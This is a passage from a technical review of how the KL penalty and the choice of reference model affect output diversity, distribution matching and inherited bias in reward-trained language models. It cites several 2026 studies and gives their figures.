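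To obtain matching, they look for a penalty whose optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). The condition for the optimum becomes a differential equation, and apart from terms that don't affect training its only solution is

E[ r(y) − log π(y) ]

This is an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1, or equivalently a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. It has the usual weakness of a uniform reference. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, this way and got unnatural text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with 7.2 under the ordinary penalty. A perplexity of 2,344 means the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 2,344 equally likely ones.

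Their practical version uses the reference again, this time to identify sensible text. The policy gets the entropy bonus where the reference's probability is at least α, and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They tested values of α from 0.1 to 0.5. Whole answers almost never have probabilities this high, so the threshold presumably applied to single tokens, whereas their theorem concerns whole answers.

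The evaluation drew two answers to each prompt and compared the trained model's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's. With β = 1, the average divergence fell from 2.23 nats to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A divergence of 1.57 is still large, equal to that of a model that always chose one of the two answers when the reward model gave that answer only a 21% chance. The Llama model's answers also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average. Their measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so better matching didn't make the text more varied.

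The measure also compares particular strings, and many strings can express the same opinion. The reference often favoured one of two random answers almost completely, which Xiao and colleagues partly attribute to differences in length. A model may strongly prefer one wording to another and still express two opinions equally often. The formula also applies to the total probability of all answers that express a given opinion, if those answers earn the same reward, and how well a model represents opinions depends on that total.

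### Do trained networks keep the reference's proportions?

The mathematics so far describes ideal training. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, tested real training in an artificial world where they could calculate the right answer exactly. A hidden Markov model, a random process whose unseen state changes over time, generated sequences of tokens. The hidden state had a task part and a nuisance part. The researchers pretrained small four-layer transformers to predict the sequences, then had them choose a token at certain points. The reward depended only on the token's class, so the two tokens in each class earned the same reward. The pretrained model preferred one or the other depending on the nuisance part of the history.

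To test whether that preference survived, Li and colleagues plotted the trained policy's log-odds between the two tokens against the reference's, with one point per history. A slope of 1 means the policy has kept the reference's preferences, and a slope of 0 means its choice within the class no longer depends on them. With β at 0.04 or above, the slopes were between 0.93 and 1.02 for GRPO, DPO and penalised reinforcement learning with exact gradients, so the trained networks came close to the optimum.

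Without a penalty, policy-gradient training collapsed each class onto one token regardless of the history. The slope fell to 0.43 with GRPO and 0.12 with exact gradients, so sampling noise wasn't the cause. Training only the output layer avoided this, which suggests that the collapse happens because all histories share internal features. The token that training collapsed onto matched the one the reference favoured on average in only five of nine combinations of model and class.

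GRPO went from collapsing diversity to preserving it at a β between 0.003 and 0.02. DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001 is below that range, though a threshold from a toy world may not carry over to a large model.

The researchers then gave a similar task to the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, using a stream of letters in the prompt. With a penalty, the log-odds between equally rewarded letters first grew and then returned to the reference's. This took up to 1,000 steps at β = 0.3 or above, and up to 10,000 at β = 0.04 in the one run they continued that long. Without a penalty, the log-odds grew ten to twenty times larger. A tenfold increase turns a 60/40 preference into about 98/2. In every run the favourite letter still varied with the history, but for any one history the policy had lost nearly all its variety.

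The slow return may partly explain why GX-Chen and colleagues saw collapse despite a penalty. Their runs in which the policy chose between 1 and 2 lasted about 500 steps and mostly used coefficients of 0.03 or less. The penalty might have restored the balance later, but a policy that has completely stopped producing one number gets no samples from which to relearn it.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their task involves a single choice that doesn't affect what comes next, and that their language models all come from one family. Nobody has measured how large either effect is on natural tasks. They also can't explain why small transformers collapse while Qwen's preferences grow stronger.

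### Typical text and social bias

A policy that keeps the reference's proportions keeps its prejudices too. One is a preference for conventional text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour answers that base models find more likely, even when the answers are equally correct. The preference then enters twice, through the reference and through the reward. Suppose the reward is a measure of quality u(y) plus a small bonus for typical text:

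r(y) = u(y) + a · log ρ(y)

With ρ as the reference, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(1 + a/β) · exp( u(y)/β )

If a and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and an answer three times as likely as another of equal quality under the reference becomes nine times as likely after training. If β is 0.01 instead, the exponent is 11 and the ratio is about 177,000 to 1. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this, because the reward model is learning the annotators' real preferences.

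The reference can also pass on social bias that did not come from the annotators. *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates the annotators' shared bias and removes it from preference training, but measures that bias relative to the reference. Its 8-billion-parameter reference signed texts with a name associated with women 46.5% of the time, and the debiased policy did so 49% of the time. According to the paper, the policy remained below 50% because of the reference. This is a mild example, since the policy had moved towards balance and the remaining gap was only one percentage point. By the log-odds rule, a much more biased reference would leave a much larger gap wherever the reward did not depend on the name.

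### The base model and the SFT model as sources of variety

Supervised fine-tuning can change the proportions before reward training begins. In the artificial world, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a network on labels from a demonstrator who always named the same token for each class. The network's choices then responded only 15% as strongly to the nuisance part of the history. Using that network as the reference would preserve the demonstrator's habits.

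*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the output diversity of real models after each stage of training. In the Think lineage, which was trained to reason at length, supervised fine-tuning left only 36% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems and 54% on geometry. In the Instruct lineage, the main loss came with DPO. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept at least 71% of its diversity on every task, with a median of 94%. In creative writing they kept almost all of it but won only about half their comparisons, probably because no reward had trained them to write better.

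These measurements favour the base model as a source of variety, but not in every case. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more varied than the data it should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset. Later training stages can also restore some variety. In the Think lineage, DPO slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and programming tasks, and reinforcement learning increased it on most tasks. A developer would therefore need to measure the diversity of each candidate reference on the task in question.

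An instruction-tuned model can be an especially poor reference when the task calls for a random choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that such models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when they should have chosen evenly. On some prompts, the log-probability gap between options exceeded 14 nats, making one option over a million times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.014 would offset a 14-nat gap, but training can't reward the less likely option until the policy produces it. If a base model still gives both options, using it as both the reference and the starting policy would provide those samples from the start.
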